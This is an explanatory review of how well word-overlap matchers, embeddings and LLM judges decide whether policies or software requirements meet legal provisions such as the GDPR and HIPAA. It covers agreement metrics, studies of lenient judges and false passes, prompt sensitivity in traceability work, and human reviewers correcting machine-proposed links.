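# How reliably language models judge whether a policy meets a standard

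## What the judge is asked, and how its answers are scored

Compliance assessment means deciding whether an organisation's written policy meets a written requirement, such as an article of a data protection law or a clause in a safety standard. A policy here is any document in which an organisation says what it does or will do, and a requirement is one demand that the policy has to meet. Lawyers and auditors have long done this by reading the documents. Companies, auditors and researchers now also use software, from programs that count the words the two texts share to large language models that take both texts as input and output a verdict.

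### Four questions inside one

A requirement might read, "The company must notify every affected user within 72 hours of discovering a data breach." Three companies' policies might address it as follows.

- "We take every data breach seriously."
- "We will notify every affected user within 72 hours of discovering a data breach."
- "We will notify every affected user within 72 hours of discovering a data breach, unless we judge that notice would harm the company."

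All three sentences are about data breaches, but only the promise without an exception commits the company to what the requirement demands. Saying that it takes breaches seriously doesn't commit the company to anything. The promise with an exception looks similar to the one without, but a company could keep it and never notify anyone, because news of a breach nearly always does the company some harm.

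An auditor who asks whether a policy "meets" a requirement is asking up to four things: whether the text is relevant to the subject, whether it commits the organisation to the required act, whether that commitment is sufficient, and whether the organisation does what the policy says. A judge that reads only documents, whether human or machine, can answer the first three questions but not the fourth.

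Much of the older research concerns only whether a text is relevant to a requirement, which it records as a "trace link". *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of such a link with an invented taxi app that collects users' personal information. The app's specification is relevant to the rules for direct collection in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, so a link to those rules is correct. But the specification leaves out users' consent, which the GDPR also requires here, and the link doesn't show that it is missing.

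Koreeda and Manning (2021) made the same distinction for contracts in *ContractNLI*. They observed that earlier datasets trained software to find which terms a contract contains, not what each term states. For each of the 607 non-disclosure agreements in their own dataset, annotators labelled 17 fixed statements as entailed by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned. The separate "not mentioned" label is useful in compliance work too, because a policy fails whether it omits a duty or refuses it, and an auditor would want to know which.

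Koreeda and Manning's software had the most trouble with exceptions. A typical agreement forbids disclosure to anyone and then exempts employees or partners, which reverses the answer for those groups. In cases where the right answer was the less common one for the statement being judged, accuracy fell from 77% to 40% when the exception was in the same clause as the rule, and from 72% to zero when it was elsewhere in the contract. There were few such cases, and the model was small by today's standards, so the figures don't indicate how a current language model would score. But they show that a system can do well on ordinary clauses and still fail on those with exceptions, which is why sufficiency needs its own test.

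The text that undercuts a commitment may also be several sections away from it, so a judge that sees only the paragraph containing the commitment will miss the contradiction. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, searched privacy policies for promises undercut by practices described elsewhere in the same document. One example is a policy that pledges not to sell personal information but also describes passing identifiers to advertising partners. A panel of three language models confirmed at least one such contradiction in 15 of 123 policies collected in 2026. No human expert checked the panel, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

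Checking a company's conduct requires evidence from outside the policy document. Brackin cites PoliCheck, a 2020 system that compared Android apps' data flows with their privacy policies and found that up to 42.4% of the apps behaved inconsistently with what their policies stated. A verdict of "satisfied" from a judge that read only the policies would not have ruled out these inconsistencies.

### Word overlap

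The simplest tools are semantic matchers, programs that score how similar two texts are and report a match when the score passes a threshold. The oldest kind counts words. In the usual scheme, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), the program counts how often each word occurs in a text and multiplies the count by a weight that grows with the word's rarity across the whole collection, commonly the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. "Breach" then counts for more than "the". Each text becomes a list of numbers, or vector, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The program compares two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

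cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so a text doesn't score higher just for being long. With word counts, the score runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. The table applies the formula to the breach requirement, using plain word counts without rarity weights so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. It also includes a flat refusal and a promise in different words.

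| Policy sentence | Cosine with the requirement | Satisfies it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will notify every affected user within 72 hours of discovering a data breach." | 0.83 | Yes |
| "We will not notify every affected user within 72 hours of discovering a data breach." | 0.80 | No |
| The promise with the exception for harm to the company | 0.72 | No |
| "We take every data breach seriously." | 0.32 | No |
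| "Once we learn that records have leaked, everyone concerned hears from us inside three days." | 0.00 | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program accepts the refusal and rejects a valid promise. Rarity weights would change the other figures but leave the reworded promise at zero. Real specifications pose the same problem. In an example from Etezadi and colleagues, a user wants to stop receiving notifications. A person can connect this with the right to withdraw consent, even though the word "consent" never appears.

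### Embeddings and a threshold

Embeddings address the vocabulary problem. A neural network turns each text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to place texts with similar content close together even when they share few words. The program then calculates the cosine as before and applies a threshold. In one version of their system, Etezadi and colleagues first trained the network on pairs of software requirements and legal provisions, pushing linked pairs towards a score of 1 and unlinked pairs towards 0, and then set the threshold at the midpoint, 0.5. Other developers choose quite different values. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95 in the code of nine similarity checks.

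An embedding would probably handle the promise about leaked records correctly. The refusal is harder, because adding "not" to a sentence changes whether it is true but little else about its content. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and a negated version. Eight of nine embedding models placed the headline closer to its negation than to its paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. The models did better in Cao's broader test. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation about 77% of the time. For pairs rated one step less similar, the paraphrase was closer roughly half the time.

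Long sentences, which are common in legal drafting, may make matters worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long official notice about grant funding. Adding "very well" to "may be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the pair gave 0.98.

Frias tested how this affects a working safety check, a program meant to flag rewrites that change the meaning of an instruction. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, but the program flags only scores below 0.60. Edits that weakened "must" to "should" were among the worst results. In one of the two test sets, every such edit scored as closer to the original than every faithful rewording did. This matters for compliance work because changing "must" to "should" often turns a commitment into an aspiration.

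However, some embeddings do partly distinguish reversals from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest configurations ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. Applying a fixed threshold lost most of this information. At the thresholds found in shipped software, accuracy averaged over the two kinds of pair never exceeded 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test sets were small and one annotator labelled them, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

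Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so the score does not depend on which text is the policy and which is the requirement. Better embeddings would not change this. A promise to notify users within 24 hours satisfies a requirement of 72 hours, but a promise of 72 hours does not satisfy a requirement of 24. The cosine is the same in both cases, so no threshold can accept the first and reject the second.

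### The LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a prompt containing the requirement, the policy text, instructions and often some worked examples, and generates a verdict or a score. A program then extracts the verdict from the model's output. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) gave a model the text of a UK financial rule, a set of compliant and non-compliant examples, and the promotion under review. The program could not parse the model's output for 7% to 16% of the ordinary test cases, and Sarkar computed the scores from the rest.

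Such a judge can in principle do what a similarity score cannot. The prompt identifies which text is the requirement and which is the policy, so the model can check the policy against the requirement and not the reverse. It can also account for a "not", an "unless" or a deadline, and assess a text as a whole, which some standards require. Sarkar points out that a financial promotion may include every required disclaimer and still mislead.

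A model's answers depend on its instructions. For finding trace links, Etezadi and colleagues instructed the model to include provisions even when a link is unlikely, and to choose at least one for every software requirement. These instructions suit a search that a person will check afterwards, but a model given similar instructions for judging whether a policy meets a standard would find something to approve in every policy.

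### One hundred verdicts

Researchers score a judge by comparing its answers with reference labels, usually the verdicts of human experts. Experts sometimes disagree, which limits how much any score can prove. Suppose experts check a policy against 100 requirements and find 70 met and 30 not met. A judge marks 85 of them as met.

| | Experts: satisfied | Experts: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
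| Judge: pass | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Judge: fail | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 68 passes and 13 failures, or 81% of the time. The 17 in the upper row are false passes, where the judge answered "satisfied" but the experts found a gap. The judge missed more than half of the policy's 30 gaps.

Precision is the share of reported matches that are right. Counting a pass as a match, it is 68 out of 85, or 80%. Recall is the share of right matches that the judge reports, here 68 out of 70, or 97%. The F2 score combines precision P and recall R in a way that gives recall more weight:

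F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

This judge's F2 is high, at 0.93, but F2 suits trace links better than verdicts on satisfaction. Researchers on trace links favour it because, as Etezadi and colleagues explain, an analyst can discard a wrong link faster than find a missing one, provided there are not too many wrong links. When a judge wrongly fails a requirement, an auditor will look again and soon find the mistake, but few people recheck a pass, so a wrong pass is more likely to go unnoticed.

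Counting gaps as the matches fixes this. For the same 100 verdicts, precision is then 13 out of 15 (87%), recall is 13 out of 30 (43%), and F2 drops to 0.48. A published precision, recall or F2 score for a compliance judge means little unless the reader knows which class the researchers counted.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both pass most things will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Po as the observed agreement and Pe as the agreement expected if the raters' verdicts were unrelated,

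κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

In the example, the experts pass 70% of the requirements and the judge passes 85%. By chance they would both pass a requirement 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of the time and both fail it 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of the time, which makes Pe 64%. Kappa is (0.81 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.47. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

Whether 0.47 is good depends on the scale used. Landis and Koch's scale labels it "moderate", though *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that they called their own cut-offs completely arbitrary. McHugh's stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out for clinical laboratories, labels the same value "weak". Neither label shows whether a judge more often passes gaps or fails satisfied requirements. The next table compares the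 lenient judge with a strict one that makes the same number of mistakes, wrongly failing 17 satisfied requirements and passing 2 gaps, and with a program that passes everything without reading it.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 81% | 81% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0 |
| F2, counting passes | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| F2, counting gaps | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0 |
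| False passes, out of 30 gaps | 17 | 2 | 30 |

Agreement does not distinguish the lenient judge from the strict one. F2 on passes ranks the strict judge last, below the program that reads nothing. Kappa ranks them correctly here and makes the program's failure obvious, but a value of 0.47 alone would not show a reader that the judge had missed most of the gaps.

Some judges give scores on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and plain kappa treats a miss by one point as no better than a miss by four. Weighted kappa charges more for larger differences. In the common quadratic version the charge is the square of the distance, so a four-point miss costs sixteen times as much as a one-point miss, and

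weighted κ = 1 − (average charge observed / average charge expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa can be high despite leniency bias, a judge's tendency to give higher compliance scores than experts do. Suppose experts give each score from 1 to 5 equally often, and a judge adds a point to every score except the fives. The judge matches the experts only on the fives, so plain kappa is exactly 0. But the average squared difference is 0.8, against 4.0 expected by chance, so quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80, which many readers would consider strong. The judge puts the policies in nearly the right order but scores four-fifths of them too high. The average signed difference between judge and expert would reveal this bias, so it should be reported alongside any weighted kappa.

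Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits studies in which several experts each read only part of the material. It is calculated as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the items. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement, using all-or-nothing for verdicts and squared distance for scores. A common convention treats an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.80 as fit for tentative conclusions. For the lenient judge's 100 verdicts, alpha is 0.46, almost the same as kappa, and neither measure shows the direction of the errors.

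If a judge also reports its confidence, researchers can check its calibration, meaning whether verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### False passes in practice

Real judges have done worse than the invented lenient one. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge whether feedback on high-school programming exercises was valid. Most of the models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid. These misses barely affected overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Combining the models' votes did not solve the problem, since they tended to be lenient on the same items. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected caught 31%.

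*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) asked four models whether chatbot answers were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. In one configuration, Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, agreed with the annotators on 85% of the answers it judged but missed 318 of 428 violations. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is 0.34. Three of the four models were lenient, missing violations more often than they raised false alarms, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite.

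The disagreement was widest on borderline answers, which the annotators had marked as only partly consistent with the Declaration. Given the same prompt and a choice of two verdicts, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of these answers inconsistent, while Fanar called 91% consistent. Policies that partly meet a requirement are common in compliance work, and on this evidence the choice of model could decide many of those verdicts. Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither judged corporate policies, so the exact rates may not apply to current models judging such policies.

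### Correcting the pass rate

A lenient judge also distorts the headline number. The policy in the example satisfies 70 requirements and the judge reports 85. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction first devised for imperfect medical tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of satisfied requirements that it passes (68/70, or 0.971), and its specificity, the share of gaps that it fails (13/30, or 0.433):

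corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the same judge passes 73 of 100 requirements in another company's policy. The formula gives (0.73 + 0.433 − 1) / 0.405, or about 40%. The gap between the two companies is 12 percentage points in the judge's report, but the true gap is about 30. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below 95%, and the overstatement grows as the true rate falls.

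The correction's accuracy depends on the judge's error rates, which are estimated from a limited number of expert labels. With only thirty gaps to test on, this judge's specificity could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.61. Over that range, a reported rate of 85% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 50% to 79%. Lee and colleagues therefore publish a confidence interval along with the formula, and a method for deciding how many labels of each kind to collect.

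Correction is still needed when the agreement score is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often a statistical test on uncorrected judge scores finds a difference between two systems that are equally good. On rating scales, for most agreement measures including quadratic weighted kappa, the risk of this error was still high at an agreement of 0.90 and returned to its proper level only above 0.99. Correction fixes totals and comparisons of this kind, but it does not identify which 17 of the 85 passes are false. An auditor who needs to know that has to read the policy again.

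## Linking software requirements to health privacy law and the GDPR

Much of the early work on matching documents to laws comes from software engineering, where "requirement" has a different meaning. A software requirement is a sentence in a specification that states what a program should do, such as "The system shall record every change to a patient's file." The specification takes the place of the policy, and engineers call each rule in the law a provision. They look for every provision relevant to a software requirement and record a trace link between the two.

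### From shared words to indicator terms

*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) describes traceability as the ability to follow a requirement's life forwards and backwards, from its origin through design, code and testing. Engineers first kept trace links for reasons that had little to do with law, such as finding which parts of a design and which tests may have to change when a customer changes one sentence of a specification. Making the links by hand is slow because a specification with 500 sentences and a design with 200 elements have 100,000 possible pairs.

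In the early 2000s researchers began to treat this as a search problem. A program used each software requirement as a query and ranked the other documents by the words they shared with it. Researchers used two refinements to match related documents that used different words. Latent semantic indexing compresses the table of word counts into far fewer dimensions, which places words that tend to occur in the same documents close together. Latent Dirichlet allocation models each document as a mixture of topics and compares the mixtures. Neither solved the problem, and Alturayeif and colleagues list low precision and missing links among the lasting weaknesses of these methods.

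Legal texts made linking requirements harder because legislators and engineers rarely use the same words. *A Subset of High-Level Security Requirements in HIPAA* lists security provisions from the US health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act). One requires procedures that "terminate an electronic session after a predetermined time of inactivity". An engineer might write, "Log users out when the workstation has been idle for ten minutes." The two requirements are much the same but have no words in common.

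The opposite problem occurs when different provisions have similar wording. HIPAA has two encryption provisions, one under access control and one under transmission security, and the cosine similarity between their texts, using plain word counts, is 0.78. A program that relies on wording will have trouble telling which provision an engineer's sentence about encryption belongs to.

In 2010, Jane Cleland-Huang and colleagues traced 1,891 requirements from ten healthcare software specifications by hand to ten HIPAA security provisions. Only 243 of the 18,910 possible pairs of a requirement and a provision (1.3%) are links. Their classifier, as Etezadi and colleagues describe it, learned "indicator terms" from links that people had already made. It gave a word more weight for a provision if the word was frequent in the requirements linked to that provision and appeared across many projects. If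 engineers' sentences about logging off often contain "idle", then "idle" becomes evidence for the logoff provision, although the law never uses the word. Later work added related terms to the legal text, taken from the web or from structured vocabularies. The dataset remained in use after these methods were replaced and became the standard benchmark.

### Kashif on the HIPAA benchmark

Etezadi and colleagues used the benchmark to test Kashif, the fine-tuned embedding matcher from the previous section, with a threshold of 0.5. They began with 38 ready-made embedding models and chose the one that best separated linked from unlinked pairs in the HIPAA data. The top model in a general ranking came only sixteenth. They then tested Kashif on one specification at a time, after training it on the others. They left out the largest specification, which has more than half of the software requirements,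 so there were 165 links to find.

Kashif found 111 of them and proposed 114 false ones. Its precision was 49%, its recall 67% and its F2 score 63%. The best of the older methods was RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained to classify pairs. It found 129 links but proposed 784 false ones, for an F2 of 41%. (The paper's text also puts Kashif's lead at 34 points, but its table supports about 22.)

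A reconstruction of the 2010 classifier found only 24 links, with 16 false ones. This poor result was partly due to its threshold. The classifier ranked the right provisions nearly as high as Kashif did, and the best possible threshold would have raised its F2 from 17% to about 38%.

Kashif's average depends heavily on one provision, audit controls, which is the duty to record and examine activity in a system. Kashif found 51 of the 53 links to this provision, and 35 of those came from a single specification. Across the other nine provisions, it found 60 of 112 links, with a precision of about 39%. On the two encryption provisions, it found 5 of 8 links and proposed 12 false ones. Its score may also be slightly inflated because the researchers chose its underlying model using the same documents they later tested it on.

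About 85% of Kashif's false links attached a provision to a software requirement that has no legal link, and it rarely confused one provision with another. Linking requirements to which no provision applies is a bigger problem in a real specification, where most sentences may be unrelated to the law in question.

### A new law with 26 provisions

Linking requirements to ten provisions about information security is relatively easy, so Etezadi and colleagues built a harder test. It uses 26 provisions from the GDPR and four specifications from outside healthcare, for a password manager, a digital services platform, a data library and a professional network. Earlier researchers had derived the provisions with a legal expert, and they range from the right to erasure to the contents of a breach notice. Two members of the team, both experienced requirements engineers, found 281 links between the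 310 software requirements and the provisions. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed, so there is no human benchmark for the scores that follow. The researchers set aside 20 software requirements as examples for prompts, which left 290 software requirements and 251 links for testing.

Kashif was trained only on HIPAA. On the new documents, it found 36 of the 251 links and proposed 330 false ones, so recall fell from 67% to 14% and precision from 49% to 10%. The same embedding model without fine-tuning found 3 links.

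Vocabulary explains part of the collapse. Kashif learned from training on HIPAA which engineering phrases go with encryption or audit logs, and that knowledge is of little use for the right to erasure. But some links don't depend on vocabulary. Etezadi and colleagues link a requirement that a user's profile include at least one charging point to the GDPR provision on consent, because a profile identifies a person and a charging point may reveal that person's location. The requirement and the provision are not similar in content, so a better embedding would not necessarily bring them together. To see the link, a reader has to work out what data the feature would collect and what the law says about such data.

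The paper's "success rate" makes the matchers look better than they were. It is the share of software requirements for which a program proposes all the right links, even if it also proposes extra ones. A program that proposes nothing therefore counts as successful on every requirement that has no links. The untuned matcher reached a success rate of about 40% this way, while missing 248 of 251 links.

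### One model, five prompts

The researchers then used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Their prompt, RICE_LRT, follows a prompt-writing template and has four parts. It describes the task and lists all 26 provisions. It gives five worked examples from the same specification, each with the reason for its links. It tells the model to look for indirect connections and to include too many provisions rather than too few, and it sets the format of the answer. The model reads one software requirement at a time and lists the provisions it would link to it.

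For comparison, they ran four prompts from earlier traceability research on the same model. Three present one software requirement and one provision and ask for a yes or no. One of these asks directly, one asks for reasoning first, and one sets out steps for matching the two texts and looking for implicit links. The fourth prompt asks for a list of all provisions that "are dependent on" the software requirement. The table shows the total results for the four specifications.

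| Method | Right links found (of 251) | False links | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned matcher | 3 | 20 | 1% | 13% |
| Kashif | 36 | 330 | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, direct yes or no | 72 | 1,855 | 29% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 33 | 88 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, set steps | 33 | 55 | 13% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, list of provisions | 138 | 1,526 | 55% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, RICE_LRT | 211 | 497 | 84% | 30% |

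RICE_LRT found 211 links, almost six times as many as Kashif. Its recall was 84%, which the paper's introduction mislabels "accuracy", and its average F2 was 61%. An analyst using it would check about 2.4 proposed provisions for each software requirement instead of 26, and would discard seven in ten of its proposals.

The other rows show how much the results depend on the prompt. Replacing the direct question with set steps cut the false links from 1,855 to 55, but it also lost more than half of the correct ones. A reader who saw only one of these rows could conclude that GPT-4o links nearly everything or nearly nothing. By contrast, rerunning RICE_LRT with different random seeds changed its average F2 by less than two points, as long as the model's randomness setting stayed at zero.

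It is less clear why RICE_LRT did so much better. It was the only prompt with worked examples, and these came from the specification under test, so the model could see how the annotators had labelled neighbouring sentences. Kashif had no such help. With two examples instead of five, F2 was still 56.5%, which suggests the number of examples matters little. The researchers report no run without examples and did not test which parts of the prompt made the difference.

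The labels are also unevenly distributed across the provisions. The right of access accounts for 114 of the 281 links, and ten of the 26 provisions have none. A program that linked every software requirement to the right of access would find those 114 links and propose 196 false ones. Its F2 would be about 40%, well above Kashif and all four of the borrowed prompts. Of the methods in the table, only RICE_LRT scores higher.

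Some of the 497 false links may be defensible. For a password manager that opens its database only if a key file is present, the annotators recorded a link to security. GPT-4o also proposed links to confidentiality and the right of access. Etezadi and colleagues suggest that such extra links could still help an analyst. That seems fair for confidentiality, but it is harder to accept for the right of access, which in the GDPR is a person's right to obtain the data an organisation holds about them. The model's explanation was about access to the database, so it seems to have confused two senses of "access".

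### Retrieval and forced answers

Asking about one pair at a time takes many calls to the model, 7,540 for 290 software requirements and 26 provisions. Developers often reduce this number by adding a retrieval step, which ranks the provisions by embedding similarity and passes only the top few to the language model. The prompt that asks for reasoning first originally came with such a step. When Etezadi and colleagues kept the 13 most similar of the 26 provisions, they lost 12.6% of the links they needed, or roughly 32 of 251. They judged this loss too large and gave the model all 26 provisions.

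A language model can't find a link to a provision that retrieval leaves out. If retrieval drops 12.6% of the correct links and the model finds 84% of the rest, overall recall is about 73%. The true figure could be higher, because the dropped links are probably those with little shared wording, and the model may miss many of these anyway. But these are also the links where a language model could improve most on a matcher.

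False links have a different source. RICE_LRT must name at least one provision for every software requirement, including the many that have no link. The paper doesn't count these, but its tables imply there are at least 102. The untuned matcher gave exactly the right answer for 105 software requirements while finding only 3 links, so for at least 102 it must have correctly named no provision. Forcing an answer for each of these produces about a hundred false links, a fifth of RICE_LRT's total, even if the model makes no other mistakes. The success rate hides this too, because it counts a wrong provision for an unlinked software requirement as a partial match.

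The instruction lowers precision more when links are rarer. Alturayeif and colleagues ran the RICE_LRT prompt on the large HIPAA specification that Kashif's test had left out. That specification has 1,064 software requirements and only 78 links, so at least 986 requirements should get no provision. A judge that found every link but also named one provision for each of these 986 would have a precision of 7%. On the data reserved for testing, the prompt had a precision of 8% and a recall of 81%. The model was therefore finding most of the right provisions, and its low precision is about what the instruction alone would produce.

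Alturayeif and colleagues did much better with a short prompt of their own. They told the model it was an expert in traceability, named the domain, and asked whether the software requirement satisfies the regulation, yes or no. They also included two examples, one linked pair and one unlinked pair, chosen for variety. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, precision was 41%, recall 84% and F2 69%. The test portion contains only about 31 links, so the two prompts' recall differs by only one link, but the short prompt produced fewer than 40 false links, compared with nearly 300 for the other.

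Small changes in wording had large effects here as well. In tests on a NASA instrument's specification, asking whether a design element "directly" fulfils a requirement, not just whether it fulfils it, raised GPT-4o mini's precision from 38% to 49% with no loss of recall. A small Llama model rejected nearly every pair when given the final prompt, which Alturayeif and colleagues attribute to the word "directly". They chose between wordings using about nine true links, so another sample might have favoured a different prompt. They conclude that people still need to review the links even with the best prompt.

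### Checking links that already exist

Links also go out of date when someone edits one of the two documents. Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, studied this in a car software project where engineers had recorded 2,132 links between high-level requirements and detailed ones for fault codes. The data contain no legal text, but checking these links is closer to judging satisfaction than judging plain relevance is, because the judge has to decide whether the detailed requirement covers the specific message or signal named in the high-level one. Two annotators judged 219 of the links invalid, with near-perfect agreement (kappa 0.96). The narrow question probably helped, as did texts that follow a few fixed patterns.

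Approving every link would have been 90% accurate. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 80% accurate. The older Claude 2 had the highest accuracy of the 13 models in this test, at 91%, but it caught only 2% of the invalid links, so its score came almost entirely from approving links.

Results improved greatly when the researchers retrieved the six most similar human-checked links, three valid and three invalid, and added them to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 98.9% accuracy and caught 93% of the invalid links. Retrieving examples is less risky than filtering provisions, because a poorly chosen example doesn't exclude the correct provision.

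Niu and colleagues then withheld all examples phrased in the same way as the requirement under test, to imitate a project in which new phrasings keep appearing. Accuracy fell by less than two points, to 97.1%, but the share of invalid links that the model approved rose from 7% to 25%. A company that monitored only accuracy would hardly notice this increase. Even with familiar phrasing, most false passes occurred because the same message name appeared in both texts, although the high-level requirement used it in the condition that starts the check, not as the message to be covered.

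The language models in these three studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably infer more of the implicit links. A stronger model still could not find a provision that retrieval had removed, and an instruction to name at least one provision would still produce false links.

### What a correct link leaves undecided

A trace link shows that a software requirement is relevant to a legal provision, not that it satisfies the provision, as the taxi app in the previous section illustrated. Each of these invented software requirements should have a link to the HIPAA provision on automatic logoff.

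- "The system shall end a session after ten minutes of inactivity."
- "The system shall end a session after thirty days of inactivity."
- "Administrators shall be able to switch off automatic logoff."

The ten-minute rule looks compliant. Thirty days is also a "predetermined time", so it fits the wording of the provision, but it would hardly protect a patient's record on an unattended screen. The option to switch logoff off could defeat the provision entirely. A tracing program would be correct to link all three requirements to the provision, but its perfect score would not show which of them an auditor should accept.

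*TraceLLM* prompts the model to judge whether a software requirement satisfies a regulation, but the reference labels record only trace links. A model that applied the prompt literally and rejected the option to switch off logoff would be marked wrong. The 84% recall therefore measures how well the answers match judgements of relevance, and a model could score higher by applying a looser test of satisfaction.

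Whether a provision is met may also depend on several requirements at once. In the large HIPAA specification, 17 software requirements are linked to access control. Together they may meet the provision even if none does alone, or they may leave a gap. A judge that sees only one requirement with the provision at a time can't tell which is true.

A missing link is also ambiguous. Three of the four GDPR specifications have links to consent, 28 in all, but none has a link to the right to withdraw consent. The GDPR gives people that right wherever an organisation relies on their consent. The specifications may have left out a requirement for withdrawal, the organisations may handle withdrawal outside the software, or they may rely on another legal basis for using the data. The labels would be correct in each case, so they don't show which explanation is true.

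Starting from the law makes it easier to see what a software specification omits. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) presents Reg2Req, a tool that identifies the clauses of a regulation that impose a duty and derives software requirements from them, with explanations in plain language. Its developers ran it on 398 clauses of the GDPR and 574 of the EU AI Act. Each derived requirement is linked to its legal source, so a team can check the list for anything missing from its own specification. In a study with 25 practitioners, the explanations improved their understanding of the derived requirements and their confidence in acting on them, and all 25 said they would use the tool as a starting point. The team still has to decide whether its specification meets each requirement.

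## Human reviewers correcting a machine's proposed links

Developers of tracing tools, including Alturayeif and colleagues, generally expect a person to check the results. This works only if the reviewer rejects most of the wrong links and keeps the right ones. Experiments since 2010 suggest that many reviewers fail to do this.

### Good lists made worse

For *Automated Requirements Traceability* (2010), Cuddeback gave 33 participants at two universities lists of proposed links to correct. A conference paper by Cuddeback, Alex Dekhtyar and Jane Huffman Hayes from the same year covers 26 of these participants. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) analysed the results of 84 software engineering students, including the original 33.

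The students matched 32 requirements for a program that formats Java code to 17 tests of that program, which took about an hour. The task did not involve law. In the researchers' answer key, 23 of the 544 possible pairs were links. The researchers set the precision and recall of each student's starting list. The table shows the averages before and after review, with 50% separating low from high. Each starting figure is the final figure minus the average change.

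| Starting list | Students | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% → 64% | 31% → 65% | 29% → 64% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% → 53% | 72% → 61% | 51% → 58% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% → 61% | 29% → 53% | 40% → 51% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% → 73% | 72% → 64% | 72% → 65% |

Students greatly improved the worst lists and made the best lists slightly worse. Final recall and F2 did not differ significantly between the four groups, although final precision did. Most likely, the students brought each list towards the level of their own judgement, which was around 60% on both measures. If so, a better tool would not have produced much better final lists. None of the 84 students found exactly the right set of links, but each of the 23 correct links was found by at least one student.

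The lists with low precision and high recall are the most relevant to legal tracing. GPT-4o's links to the GDPR in the previous section would be in this group, with 30% precision and 84% recall. Students removed many false links from such lists but also ended up with about 15% fewer correct ones. Telling a model to include doubtful links raises recall, but a reviewer may then undo part of that gain.

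### Effort, experience and hesitation

Dekhtyar and colleagues tested 11 other factors that might explain the results, adjusting for the quality of the starting list. Experience, confidence, time taken, effort spent looking for missing links, and whether students used software or paper made no significant difference.

The one significant factor was how much effort students said they put into checking the proposed links. The 14 who rated their effort 4 or 5 out of 5 rejected many correct links and finished with an average recall of 45%, compared with 65% for those who gave lower ratings. This doesn't prove that careful checking is harmful, because students rated their own effort and testing 11 factors makes a chance result more likely. The strongest result had a p-value of 0.008, and a standard correction for 11 tests would require a value below 0.005.

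In *Improving Traceability Recovery Techniques Through the Study of Tracing Methods*, Kong (2012) examined activity logs from 13 of the students. All five who started with an F2 below 60% improved it, while five of the eight who started above 70% lowered it. One student began with 18 links, 16 of them correct, and submitted 33, only 12 of them correct. Another removed seven false links but also lost six correct ones.

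Kong also found that the 13 students' mistakes followed several different patterns over time, with some students making runs of errors near the beginning or end of the task. Kong reports that students often decided wrongly when they struggled over a link. However, about three-quarters of the decisions on true links that took 30 seconds or more were right, so hesitation was at most a weak warning sign. Hesitating may slow reviewers down more than it reduces their accuracy. *Departures from Optimality* (2013) compared analysts' searches with a mathematical model of efficient foraging, and found that the analysts considered too many kinds of information and stayed too long with unproductive material.

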